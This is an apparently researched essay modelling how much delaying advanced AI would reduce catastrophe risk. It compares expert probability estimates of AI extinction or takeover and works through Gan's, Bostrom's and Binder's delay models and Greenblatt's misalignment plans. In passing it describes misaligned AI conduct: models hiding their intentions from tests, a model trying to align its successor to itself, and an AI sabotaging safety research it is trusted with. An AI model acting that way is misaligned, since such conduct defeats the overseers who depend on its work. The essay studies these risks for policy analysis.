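Individual forecasts cover a wider range. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave one in September 2026 that made news worldwide (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports another from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes older figures from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Gan cites a 2022 estimate from Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters. The highest estimate comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that literally everyone would die if anyone built a superintelligence with methods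 like today's.

| Source of the judgment | Probability | Event | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, median | 0.38% | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 |
| Tournament AI experts, median | 3% | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 |
| AI researchers, median | 5% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date |
| Nanda | At least 10% | Extinction | No date |
| Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills everyone | Within ten years |
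| Amodei | 10–25% | A catastrophe on the scale of civilization | No date |
| Bengio | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | No date |
| Samotsvety | 25% | Takeover by misaligned AI | By 2100 |
| AI Futures Project | 75% | Irreversible AI takeover | During a full-speed takeoff of 18 months |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Near certainty | Everyone dies | If anyone builds superintelligence with present methods |

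Some of the most worried experts do not put a number on the risk. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". A delay model requires a numerical estimate, so it cannot use this statement.

A forecast for a fixed period has to be adjusted before it can serve as p0, the risk of launching today. Someone might put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at 10%. If the chance of a launch in that time is 50%, and nothing short of a launch could kill everyone, the risk per launch is 20%. That is the risk at the launch date, after researchers have made some progress. If the launch is five years away and research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the 10% forecast implies a p0 of 34%.

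The 75% estimate is already conditional on the takeoff happening, so it doesn't need the first adjustment. But the takeoff covers only the period from fully automated programming to AI that outperforms top experts, so the estimate leaves out any later danger, including the step to superintelligence. Gan assumes that there is no such later danger, for instance because an expert-level AI that is still under control could help align its successors.

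Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of catastrophe depends on how the technology is built. If they are right, waiting helps only if people use the time to find a different method.

### What more time would buy

In the AI Futures Project's example, a safety-case regime lowers the risk from 75% to about 40%. Under this regulation, outside assessors estimate the risk each company is running, and the government caps that risk. America's lead over China limits the delay to about a year.

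Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranks five scenarios by how much political will they require.

- In Plan A, strong international cooperation provides about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled takeoff. The risk of AI takeover is 7%.
- In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years.
- In Plan C, the leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months on reducing misalignment.
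- In Plan D, a small team inside a company that offers little support does what it can with limited computing power. The risk is about 45%.
- In Plan E, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. The risk is 75%.

The AI Futures Project also calls its own proposal Plan A. In its scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In July 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, put the chance of total catastrophe under this plan at roughly 15%, according to 80,000 Hours' interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks a loss of control is more likely than not without such a plan. The project puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%.

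Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided developers use the time to advance alignment. This supports a high rate of risk reduction, but he gives no before-and-after figures from which to estimate it.

Where there are figures, they convert to a yearly rate if all the improvement came from time:

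g = 1 − (risk after / risk before)^(1/years)

| Judgment | Risk before and after | Years | Implied yearly reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's estimate | 50% to 49% | 1 | 2% |
| Binder's example | Any starting risk | 1 | 10% |
| Full-speed takeoff to Kokotajlo's estimate for Plan A | 75% to 15% | 10 | 15% |
| Greenblatt, Plan D to Plan A | 45% to 7% | 10 | 17% |
| AI Futures Project, safety-case regime | 75% to 40% | About 1 | 47% |

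The last row implies much faster progress than the others. It is also the one that Gan uses to fit his model.

### How Gan turns a judgment into a rate

Gan's model follows one AI developer through the takeoff. Capability F rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and the monthly hazard of catastrophe is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × F′] × exp(−S)

Here h is the state hazard of operating a model with capability F, k is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, and F′ is the monthly gain. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to it halves the hazard. Knowledge carries over to later models, so a month of research at the beginning also lowers the hazard at the end.

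To estimate how fast S grows, Gan converts the AI Futures Project's two probabilities into cumulative hazards, 1.386 for the 75% and 0.511 for the 40%. To explain the difference, he models the safety-case regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, after which development follows the same path as at full speed. During the pause, safety research gets its usual 5% of computing power, and total computing power doesn't grow.

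If research adds σ to the stock of knowledge each month, the pause multiplies all the later hazard by exp(−12σ). It also costs something, because the existing model stays in use for another year. Its hazard is only about 0.002 a month and falls as knowledge accumulates, so the whole year adds just 0.018. The equation is therefore

0.018 + 1.386 × exp(−12σ) = 0.511

which gives a σ of 0.086. One month of research removes 1 − exp(−0.086), or 8.3%, of the hazard at every later stage. Twelve months remove 64%.

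Gan's 64% isn't directly comparable with Binder's 10%, because Gan's is a share of the cumulative hazard and Binder's is a share of the probability. The two measures are almost the same when the risk is small. A year of research at Gan's rate would cut a 10% risk to 3.7%, a reduction of 63%, but it would cut a 75% risk only to 39%, a reduction of 48%, because a large cumulative hazard can fall a long way while catastrophe remains likely. On either measure, Gan's rate is several times Binder's. After three years, a 75% risk would be down to 6% at Gan's rate and 55% at Binder's.

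Small changes in the original judgment change the fitted rate considerably. If the safety-case regime lowered the risk to 50% instead of 40%, the same calculation would give 51% a year, and if it lowered the risk to 60%, the rate would be 36%. If 40% were right but took a two-year pause to achieve, the rate would be 41%. The AI Futures Project offered round numbers as an example, and they can't justify choosing one of these rates over another.

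Gan's rate of 64% a year also can't continue for long if Kokotajlo's estimate is roughly right. Ten years at that rate would reduce a 75% risk to less than 0.01%, whereas Kokotajlo expects a risk of about 15% after a decade. Gan himself applies the rate only to a takeoff of at most 30 months. In the project's combined figures, the risk falls from 75% to 40% in the first year and then to 15% over the next nine. The later decline is about 10% a year, the same as in Binder's example. The figures describe different policies and slightly different events, so the match is probably a coincidence. Even so, an early drop followed by slower progress is more plausible than a 64% reduction every year for a decade.

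### Time is only one part of each plan

All these calculations attribute the entire improvement to time, but the plans differ in many ways besides length. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this about its own example, and prefers safety cases to a simple slowdown because they would push companies towards safer but more expensive designs, closer monitoring, and withdrawing models that misbehave. If a company catches its model trying to align the next model to itself, a slower schedule helps, but the company should above all stop using that model.

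The project's arithmetic doesn't clearly include a delay. The project calculates that a 40% total risk, divided among three companies, averages roughly 1% a month for each. A cumulative hazard of 0.511 spread over three companies and the 18 months of the full-speed takeoff is 0.95% a month, which is close to the project's figure. With an extra year, it would be 0.57%. Gan calls his 12-month pause a modelling assumption, and a different assumption gives a different rate. If the other measures would cut the hazard by 40% without any delay, a year of waiting would have to remove only about 40% of the remaining hazard, rather than 64%.

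Greenblatt's plans show the problem even more clearly. The risk falls by 30 percentage points between Plan E and Plan D, although the main change is that a small team is trying. Attributing that fall to waiting would imply an infinite rate. Plan A has a decade more than Plan D, but it also has international cooperation, far more investment in safety, and leaders willing to stop when something goes wrong. If the other changes alone would halve the 45% risk, the ten years would account for a fall from 22.5% to 7%, or 11% a year. If the other changes alone would cut the risk to 15%, the rate would be 7% a year. Both rates are well below the 17% in the table.

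Alongside the delay in *AI 2040*, developers also publish all their frontier research, several countries catch up with the leader, and governments can destroy newly added chips if the agreement fails. The pause can continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment, so part of the benefit comes from being able to wait for good news. Semafor compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders put aside politics, personal interest and greed. Kokotajlo's 15% therefore doesn't apply to a ten-year delay that a government imposes without that cooperation.

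The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Extra effort may achieve little without time to use it, in which case some of the value of the plans' other features depends on the delay. Isolating the effect of delay would require judgments of the same plan at two different lengths, such as Plan A with five years and with ten. The published figures don't include such a pair.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) raises a related objection to p0, arguing that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully people build AI and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. Delay models can account for this only by using a separate p0 and risk-reduction rate for each level of care. A model that combines the 75% initial risk of a reckless race with the risk-reduction rate of a careful international project will overstate how much risk a delay removes.

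### The case for expecting little, and for expecting much

Amodei thinks the value of a year of delay depends on when it comes. He says a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time couldn't act coherently or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying them to prevent later dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show failures such as deception, which makes them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". On this view, slow safety progress in the past is not a reason to expect slow progress in the next year.

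AI can also do some of the alignment research. Kokotajlo thinks that human researchers alone probably couldn't solve alignment in a decade, but he finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, could do it in a few years. The rate of safety progress therefore depends on whether developers can first build AIs trustworthy enough to do this research.

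He expects little from a delay of a few months, for several reasons. Tests could miss a misaligned AI that was hiding its intentions. Developers may have to change their methods more than once on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes halt and restart a training run. Safety features can also take extra time, just as seat belts and airbags add to the price of a car. He thinks the whole task will probably take more than a year.

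Some people doubt that even ten years would be enough. One commenter on *AI 2040* guessed that humanity could be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon, and wanted to use a much longer delay to raise human intelligence. Kokotajlo replied that enhancing most of the population would be almost impossible within 30 years. Another commenter put the chance of extinction or a lasting loss of control at 98% if AI research continues in anything like its present form. This commenter thought regulating the big data centres wouldn't be enough, because researchers may publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware. That would end a delay without warning, even with a treaty in place.

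People with a very low p0 also expect little from delay, because they see little risk to remove. If the launch risk is 0.38%, a year of delay that halves it removes 0.19 percentage points. A year that halves a 75% risk removes 37.5 points, almost 200 times as much. Two people who agree on the rate of safety progress can therefore disagree about the value of delay if their estimates of p0 differ.

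The sharpest recent disagreement is between Amodei and the AI Futures Project. In his second essay, Amodei says that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that a full pause would be neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, answers that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, which probably requires an agreement with China. Part of this dispute is about the target level of risk. Amodei's first essay promises a great reduction, and going from 75% to 40% in a year would be one, but a 40% risk is not very small. Even at Gan's high rate, getting from 75% to 1% would take almost five years.

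They also disagree about how much delay the proposed rules would produce. Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly stronger model to develop the next one. Lifland estimates that this would postpone expert-level AI by about three and a half to five months. Four months of research would remove 29% of the later hazard at Gan's fitted rate, and 3.5% of the risk at Binder's rate of 10% a year.

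## Whether safety progress comes with time or with effort

Any yearly rate of risk reduction depends on an assumption about how much work people do in the year. If a hundred researchers lowered the launch risk by 10% in a year, ten thousand would presumably lower it by more. Researchers might also learn more from a year of examining a nearly finished superintelligence than from a year of examining chatbots.

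Safety progress might depend mainly on calendar time, because researchers have to wait for experiments to finish and for faults to appear in deployed systems. In that case, almost any pause helps. If progress depends on accumulated effort, a pause helps only to the extent that people and computers work on safety during it. If progress depends on access to more capable systems, a pause that stops development early could last years and produce little safety progress.

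### One pause, three uses of the computing power

Gan's model combines time and effort. An AI developer normally gives a share s0 of its computing power, 5%, to safety research. If it changes the share to s, safety knowledge grows at this multiple of its usual speed:

y(s) = ψ + (1 − ψ) × (s/s0)^α

Here ψ is the part of learning that needs no dedicated computing power, such as what the developer learns from models its customers already use. The exponent α determines how quickly the returns to extra computing power diminish. Gan sets both to 1/2 as illustrations, not estimates. Putting all computing power into safety research multiplies that research's share by 20 but makes learning only 2.74 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × √20).

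The effect of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff depends on how the developer uses its computing power during the pause. If safety research keeps its usual 5% share, the fitted yield of 0.086 a month adds up to 1.03 over the year, which multiplies all later hazard by exp(−1.03), or 0.36. If the developer gives all its computing power to customers, safety learning continues at half speed and the multiplier is 0.60. If it moves its capability research budget, normally half of its computing power, into safety, learning is 2.16 times as fast as usual and the multiplier is 0.11. Starting from a 75% risk, and with the same development path after the pause, the chance of catastrophe would be about 40% with the usual share, 57% if customers get all the computing power, and 15% if the capability budget goes to safety.

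The results depend heavily on ψ. The table gives the multiplier on later hazard for the same pause, keeping α at 1/2.

| Use of computing power during the pause | Time only (ψ = 1) | Gan (ψ = 1/2) | Effort only (ψ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to customers | 0.36 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Usual 5% for safety | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Capability research moved to safety | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The middle row is the same in every column because the formula sets the speed to 1 at the usual share. It is also the only row supported by an outside judgment, the AI Futures Project's that risk falls from 75% to 40%. That judgment is compatible with every column, so it can't show whether safety progress comes with time or with effort.

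In Gan's main scenario, learning depends on the share of computing power, not the amount, even though the total doubles every six months. A developer with four times as many chips therefore learns no faster at the same share. If learning depended on the amount, the half that uses computing power would be twice as fast by the end of the year, and a pause at the usual share would multiply later hazard by about 0.28 instead of 0.36.

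Growth in computing power also reduces the share of it needed to resume development. After a year's wait, the developer could repeat its original path with 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50%. Gan examines a plan in which the developer works only on safety for that year, then repeats the 18-month takeoff while using all its spare computing power for safety. At his fitted productivity, the chance of catastrophe falls to 2%. Customers would get no service for 30 months, and the result also depends on lessons from the first model still protecting people from the last one.

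### A growing field with diminishing returns

About 300 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2022, and about 600 did in 2025. Another 500 or so worked on governance, advocacy and other non-technical questions in 2025. The number of technical staff grew by roughly 21% a year between 2010 and 2025. These figures mostly cover organisations that specialise in safety, so they leave out many academics and Chinese groups.

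Three leading machine-learning conferences accepted 48 papers on AI safety in 2022 and 744 in 2025, a fifteenfold increase, while the technical staff only doubled. Most of the growth came from researchers with no visible link to the specialist organisations or their funders. Either the staff count or the paper count could stand for "effort", but neither measures how much of it goes to the most dangerous failures. Of the 2,328 safety papers accepted at these conferences between 2019 and mid-2026, 657 were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Only 34 were about scheming and deception, and 9 were about control, which means getting safe work out of an AI that might be misaligned.

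Each additional unit of effort also achieves less as the total grows. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, considers problems whose difficulty is almost unknown, which might take ten researcher-years to solve or ten thousand. For such problems, the chance of success rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent. Each doubling of the total adds about the same chance, and the value of one more unit of work falls in proportion to 1/x, where x is the total.

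If the transition risk is the chance that the safety problem is still unsolved at launch, this rule gives

p = p0 − b × ln(E/E0)

where E is all the work so far, E0 is its value today, and b measures how much the work achieves. The rate that a delay model needs is the yearly fall in risk divided by the remaining risk:

r = b × (E′/E) / p

where E′ is the work people do in a year. The conversion therefore needs a forecast of effort as well as an estimate of what effort achieves.

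For example, suppose the risk today is 20% and each doubling of total work removes 5 percentage points. In a field that has long grown by 21% a year, all past work equals about 5.2 years of work at the current pace, so r is now 6.9% a year. If the growth continues, total work doubles every 3.6 years and the risk falls linearly, reaching 5% after 11 years. If the field stays at its present size, reaching 5% takes 37 years. After a decade, r would be 22% a year in the growing field and 3.8% in the static one. Binder's constant rate lies between these paths, so using it implicitly assumes how much hiring the field will do.

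### Steps that cannot be hurried

Some research has to happen in sequence. In 2014 Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, called this "serial depth" and compared it to a skyscraper, where builders can't start a storey before they finish the one below. If a fraction f of a project's time goes to steps that nobody can shorten, n times as much labour makes the whole project faster by a factor of at most

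1 / (f + (1 − f)/n)

If a one-year project includes three months of steps that extra labour can't speed up, such as training runs on a fixed set of chips, ten times the labour shortens it to 3.9 months, and a thousand times the labour to just over three. Ord was less sure of this effect than of the others he discussed. The business examples he knew of suggested that work needs to start a couple of years ahead at most, and he didn't know how far ahead deep research would have to start.

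AI could supply the extra labour. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei reports that within four years AI models went from barely being able to program to writing most of the code at leading AI companies. Chen and colleagues found that agents also beat experienced researchers at reducing well-defined alignment failures. But coding is only part of safety research, and writing a large share of the code does not imply an equally large gain in speed. If coding took 60% of a project's time and AI made it instantaneous, the project would go two and a half times as fast.

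Human review could become the slowest step in safety research. Until people can be sure that an AI is trustworthy, they have to check its safety research, because a misaligned system might sabotage it. Beyond a certain point, a smarter or faster AI would only add to the work waiting for review. Developers could avoid this delay by letting AIs check one another, but they would first need good reason to trust those AIs. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports automating alignment research because human researchers are "too scarce and slow", but still argues that the amount of time the AIs get matters.

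Safety research also needs a minimum amount of time in Gan's scenario, where the developer must keep the hazard below about 0.05 a month. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times that limit, so research has to halve it 5.8 times. Even with all computing power on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the whole task takes at least 17 months. If research were half as productive as Gan assumes, it would take 34 months, longer than the 30 his deadline allows, and there would be no more computing power to reallocate. But this minimum depends on his learning function, and a larger α would shorten it.

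### When an hour of work counts most

The date of the work matters as well as the amount. Ord compares people's view of distant dangers to nearsightedness, because they can't make out the details. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety may discover that she chose the wrong part of the problem, that others would have solved it anyway, or that later tools would have made it easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research later.

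Ord made an exception for work that increases later effort or improves its direction. An hour spent recruiting people early on could produce a hundred hours of work later. He therefore recommended more field-building, training and priority-setting early on, and more direct research later. He expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away.

Cotton-Barratt replied that nobody knows when AI will arrive. If it arrives early, few people will have worked on its safety, so with diminishing returns each hour of work counts for more. He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away, using guesses from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. By their median estimates, the early case was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, present work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and it would receive a tenth as much total work. Multiplying 0.22 by 1.5 and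 10 gives 3.3, so an extra hour of work on the early case was worth about three times as much as an hour on the later one.

The answer changed when he assumed that work now attracts proportionally more work later. Preparing for the later case was then about one and a half times as valuable. The guesses also varied enough that using a different researcher's figures could reverse the result. These guesses are weak evidence for either policy, but they show that the value of early work depends heavily on whether it makes the field grow.

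In a delay model, the yearly fall in risk can be a poor measure of that year's work. Training 500 new researchers might leave the launch risk unchanged for two years and then double the rate at which it falls. Someone who measured r during those two years would conclude that waiting was pointless. Ord's case for postponing direct research has weakened since 2014, because researchers can now study systems that show deception and power-seeking.

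### A burst of progress once the system exists

Bostrom's "safety windfall" depends on researchers having access to the finished system. Before it exists, they study its predecessors and develop methods they hope will work on it, without knowing which algorithms will matter. Once they have it, they can run it under tight restrictions, raise its capabilities slowly while looking for failures, and test oversight methods on the actual model. He expects the gains to slow as researchers use up the most promising ideas.

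To combine phases with different speeds, Bostrom multiplies each phase's continuous rate by the years spent in it and adds up the results:

p = p0 × exp(−(r1t1 + r2t2 + …))

Bostrom's phase speeds are assumptions, as are the ones in this example. Suppose research removes the remaining risk at a rate of 10% a year before the system exists, 70% a year during the first three months afterwards, and 40% a year during the next twelve. Those fifteen months of research on the finished system would cut a 20% risk to 8.9%. Fifteen months of earlier research would cut it only to 17.5%, and reaching 8.9% at that pace would take 7.7 years. This gap is why Bostrom often recommends a late pause.

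Gan tested whether a late pause works better if safety research becomes more productive as capability rises. In each case the pause lasts 12 months and moves computing power from capability research to safety. Even if safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff, pausing at the start is still best and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 60 percentage points. Capability reaches its halfway point only in month 15 of 18, so most of the productivity gain comes when the models are already dangerous and little of the takeoff is left to protect.

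Early knowledge might also fail to transfer to later models. If half of it loses its value over the takeoff, a pause at the start lowers the risk by 44 points instead of 60, but the best date moves only to month 2. A substantially later pause is better only when Gan assumes both fading knowledge and rising productivity. The best date is then month 9, when a pause lowers the risk by 48 points, compared with 45 for a pause at the start. In his scenario, losing early knowledge reduces the benefit of a pause far more than choosing the wrong date does.

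The two models differ most in how dangerous they assume a finished system is before launch. In Gan's scenario, merely running the current model becomes so dangerous near the end that, at the usual safety share, pausing adds more risk than it removes after month 15.9. That cutoff shifts to month 16.7 if capability research is moved to safety, and to month 14.8 if everything is given to customers. A pause at the end, when Bostrom expects the windfall, would therefore increase risk overall. Bostrom's basic timing model counts the AI catastrophe risk only at launch, which makes sense if developers can keep the finished system contained while they study it. Someone who doubts that they can should put less weight on the windfall, however fast the research would go.

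### When a pause slows the research

A pause can lower r if it stops the development of tools that safety researchers use, as a ban on training stronger models would. Postponing only the launch would let those tools keep improving. Suppose research with today's AI removes 10% of the remaining risk a year, and the continuous rate would double each year if AI kept improving. Three years of research would then lower a 20% risk to 14.6% with today's AI, or to 9.6% with improving AI. The ban would still be safer if continued development made the eventual launch more than about one and a half times as dangerous, for example because further training strengthened reward-seeking.

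One of the AI Futures Project's proposals would make companies do their AI research with nine-month-old models. Gan applies the restriction only to capability research, so safety researchers would keep the newest models. A rule that covered all research would be easier to enforce, since nobody would have to distinguish safety research from capability research, but it would also slow safety work.

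Bostrom warns that badly designed regulation could also reduce how much real work researchers do during a pause, by filling their time with compliance and box-ticking. He adds that campaigns for a pause might increase funding for safety research even if they fail, because governments may find funding more acceptable than a halt.

A modeller can combine these effects by multiplying the usual rate by one factor for effort and another for tools:

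r during the pause = usual r × effort factor × tool factor

With Gan's learning function, moving capability research into safety gives an effort factor of 2.16. If frozen tools make research half as productive as it would otherwise have been, the product of effort and productivity is 1.08, and r hardly changes. If the developer gives its computing power to customers instead, the effort factor is 0.5 and the product is 0.25. A usual r of 0.105, which removes 10% of the risk a year, would then fall to 0.026, which removes 2.6% a year.

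## How the recommended delay changes with each input

If a pause slows safety research so that it removes 2.6% of the remaining risk a year instead of 10%, the best length for the pause also changes. The calculations below start from Binder's example and change one number at a time to show how much each input matters. In that example, the initial risk is 20%, research removes 10% of the remaining risk a year, and the background hazard is 0.1% a year. The best wait is 29 years, after which the launch carries a risk of 0.94%. The aim is to maximize humanity's chance of survival, without discounting the future.

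### The background hazard

| Background hazard a year | Where the value comes from | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | Natural dangers, bound from the genus *Homo* | 93 years | 0.001% |
| 1 in 87,000 | Natural dangers, tighter bound from *Homo sapiens* | 71 years | 0.01% |
| 1 in 14,000 | Natural dangers, loosest bound | 54 years | 0.07% |
| 0.008% | Superforecasters, extinction without AI | 53 years | 0.08% |
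| 0.04% | Tournament experts, extinction without AI | 38 years | 0.4% |
| 0.077% | Ord, existential catastrophe without AI | 31 years | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | Binder's example | 29 years | 0.9% |
| 0.17% | Specialists in 2008, extinction without AI | 24 years | 1.6% |
| 1% | A government's own risk of nuclear destruction | 7.9 years | 8.7% |
| 2.5% | Ordinary mortality | 5 months | 19.2% |

The natural rates give the longest waits because they leave out every danger that people create.

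Estimates of the total hazard without AI range from 0.008% a year, which gives a wait of 53 years, to 0.17% a year, which gives a wait of 24. The method of removing AI from a forecast matters about as much as the choice of forecaster. Counting only the superforecasters' medians for nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens lowers their hazard to 0.0011% a year and lengthens the wait from 53 years to 72. Switching from the superforecasters to the experts shortens the wait by 15 years.

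The last two rows describe the survival of a particular state and a particular person. A government that feared for its own survival would launch about 21 years earlier than one that cared about humanity as a whole.

### The pace of research

| Share of the risk that research removes a year | Best wait | Risk at launch | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | 20% | 80.0% |
| 0.5% | 37 years | 16.6% | 80.4% |
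| 1% | 79 years | 9.0% | 84.0% |
| 2% | 72 years | 4.7% | 88.7% |
| 2.6% | 65 years | 3.7% | 90.3% |
| 10% | 29 years | 0.94% | 96.2% |
| 17% | 19 years | 0.53% | 97.6% |
| 50% | 7.1 years | 0.14% | 99.1% |
| 64% | 5.2 years | 0.10% | 99.4% |
| 90% | 2.7 years | 0.04% | 99.7% |

Once research removes more than about 0.4% of the risk a year, the recommended delay rises steeply, peaks at 80 years when the rate is just over 1%, and then falls. The chance of success keeps rising as research gets faster, whether the delay is getting longer or shorter.

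With McAleese's estimate of the first year's safety progress, about 2%, the recommended delay is 72 years. It falls to 19 years with the 17% implied by Greenblatt's plans, and to about five with the 64% that Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments. If a pause slowed research from the usual 10% a year to 2.6%, it would have to last more than twice as long, and the launch that followed would still be four times as dangerous.

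### The initial risk

| Initial risk | Best wait | Chance of success if the launch is today | Chance of success after the best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 months | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 5% | 16 years | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| 20% | 29 years | 80.0% | 96.2% |
| 50% | 38 years | 50.0% | 95.4% |
| 80% | 42 years | 20.0% | 95.0% |

The recommended delay grows little once the initial risk is high. Raising the initial risk from 1% to 5% adds 15 years, but raising it from 50% to 80% adds only four and a half, and a risk of 99% gives a delay of just 44 years. Two people who put the risk at 50% and 99% would therefore recommend similar launch dates if they agreed on the pace of research.

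In the last column, a technology with an initial 80% chance of killing everyone becomes a good bet after 42 years, but only if research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year until then. Many people who put the initial risk at 80% do so because they expect research to go badly, so their estimate of g would also be low. With an initial risk of 80% and a g of 1%, the best wait is 217 years.

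The table also treats the initial risk as known. In Bostrom's version with an unknown risk and safety tests, the tests lengthened the average wait under some schedules of safety progress and shortened it under others. The largest increase was from 1.3 years to 3.2, with the average risk at launch falling from 20.2% to 17.3%. The largest decrease was from 6.3 years to 4.2, with a slightly higher risk at launch. These figures discount later years of life, but they illustrate why better information about the initial risk does not always justify a longer delay.

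### A rival

Adding a rival sharply shortens the recommended wait. The table gives the developer's best wait if a rival's launch would be as dangerous as the developer's own would be today (20%) and if it would be much more dangerous (50%).

| Yearly chance that the rival launches | Rival's launch risk 20% | Rival's launch risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 years | 29 years |
| 2% | 15 years | 7.9 years |
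| 5% | 9.9 years | 1.8 years |
| 10% | 6.4 years | None |

With the more dangerous rival, the best wait falls to zero when the rival's launch rate reaches 6.8% a year. The rival would then take 15 years on average to launch, so launching immediately can be the best choice even when a competitor is far from ready.

These waits assume that the rival could launch on any day and that its risk never falls.

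### Years of life instead of survival

The next table compares the best wait for humanity's survival with the best wait under Bostrom's person-affecting aim. Each cell gives the survival wait first, assuming a background hazard of 0.1%, and then the wait from Bostrom's table. Waits are in years unless marked as months.

| Risk removed a year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
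| 0.1% | none / none | none / none | 3 months / none | 470 / none | 642 / 16.9 |
| 1% | none / none | 79 / none | 170 / none | 217 / 14.3 | 234 / 31.4 |
| 10% | 16 / none | 29 / 8.1 months | 38 / 9.4 | 42 / 13.8 | 44 / 15.5 |
| 50% | 5.1 / 6.8 months | 7.1 / 2.6 | 8.4 / 3.9 | 9.1 / 4.6 | 9.4 / 4.8 |
| 90% | 2.1 / 8.2 months | 2.7 / 1.3 | 3.1 / 1.7 | 3.3 / 1.9 | 3.3 / 2.0 |

The 31.4 years in the last column comes from Bostrom's formula and replaces the 14.3 in the online table. An average person could expect to live about 186 more years if the launch came after 14.3 years, and about 218 more if it came after 31.4.

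When both models recommend some delay, the difference between their recommended delays depends only on the pace of safety research. The difference is about 200 years when research removes 1% of the risk a year, 28 years at 10%, 4.5 years at 50%, and 1.4 years at 90%. People who disagree completely about the ethics of future generations can therefore still choose launch dates in the same decade if research is fast, but if it is slow, the choice of date depends mostly on their ethical views.

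The risk at launch also differs greatly between the models. If the initial risk is 50% and progress is 5% a year, the recommended delay under Bostrom's formula is 8.8 years, which leaves a 32% chance that everyone dies. This risk is acceptable under the formula because an average person could then still expect 774 more years of life. Under the survival aim, the best delay is 64 years and the risk at launch is 1.9%.

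### A ceiling and a deadline

Gan's scenario provides a third set of parameters, with a 75% risk at full speed and research that removes 8.3% of all later hazard each month. With those numbers and a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the recommended wait under Binder's rule would be more than six years. Gan allows only one year, the time a rival would need to catch up, so the rival limits the delay in this scenario long before asteroids or pandemics would.

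Gan also replaces the launch threshold with a ceiling on the monthly hazard. A developer close to the ceiling has to slow down and move the freed computing power into safety research until it has enough knowledge to proceed. Gan set the ceiling at 4.9% a month for three companies combined, so that staying under it would require exactly 12 months of delay at the fitted productivity of research. If research is half as productive, the same ceiling requires 25 months of delay, and at a quarter of the productivity it requires 52.

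The three models respond to disappointing research in quite different ways.

| Productivity of research | Best wait for survival | Best wait for years of life | Delay under the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 29 years | 8 months | 12 months |
| Half | 45 years | None | 25 months |
| A quarter | 65 years | None | 52 months |

The first two columns start from a 20% risk and progress of 10% a year, and the last uses the scenario's own figures. A fixed ceiling on risk stays the same when research is slower, so halving research productivity roughly doubles the delay. Under Binder's rule, the acceptable risk at launch rises when research is slower, so the delay grows by only about half. When the aim is to maximize years of life, slower research makes the safety gained in a year worth less than the lives lost during it, so the recommended delay falls to zero.

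A ceiling on each month's danger can raise the total danger. Gan finds that at a quarter of the fitted research productivity, the ceiling raises the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 95%. The developer stays within the monthly limit but spends years operating dangerous models while it waits for slow research to catch up. This comparison adjusts the underlying hazards so that racing at full speed always carries a 75% risk. If the hazards are not adjusted, halving research productivity raises the full-speed risk to 93.5%, and the ceiling lowers it to 88.1% with 33 months of delay, though the delay is too long under either assumption.

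No policy can guarantee both the ceiling and a delay of at most a year unless the regulator is sure that research is at least 0.57 times as productive as the fitted value, which means removing about 45% of later hazard a year instead of 64%. Gan constructs a policy that guarantees both at 0.69, or about 51% a year. Under this policy, the developer spends a year only on safety research, then repeats the original development path with all its spare computing power on safety. It is unknown whether any policy works between 0.57 and 0.69.

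Slightly different readings of the AI Futures Project's example give fitted rates between 36% and 64% a year. A different reading would also change the fitted hazards, so these rates don't translate directly into the required productivity. But the range shows that the source judgments are too imprecise for a regulator to determine whether research meets that requirement.

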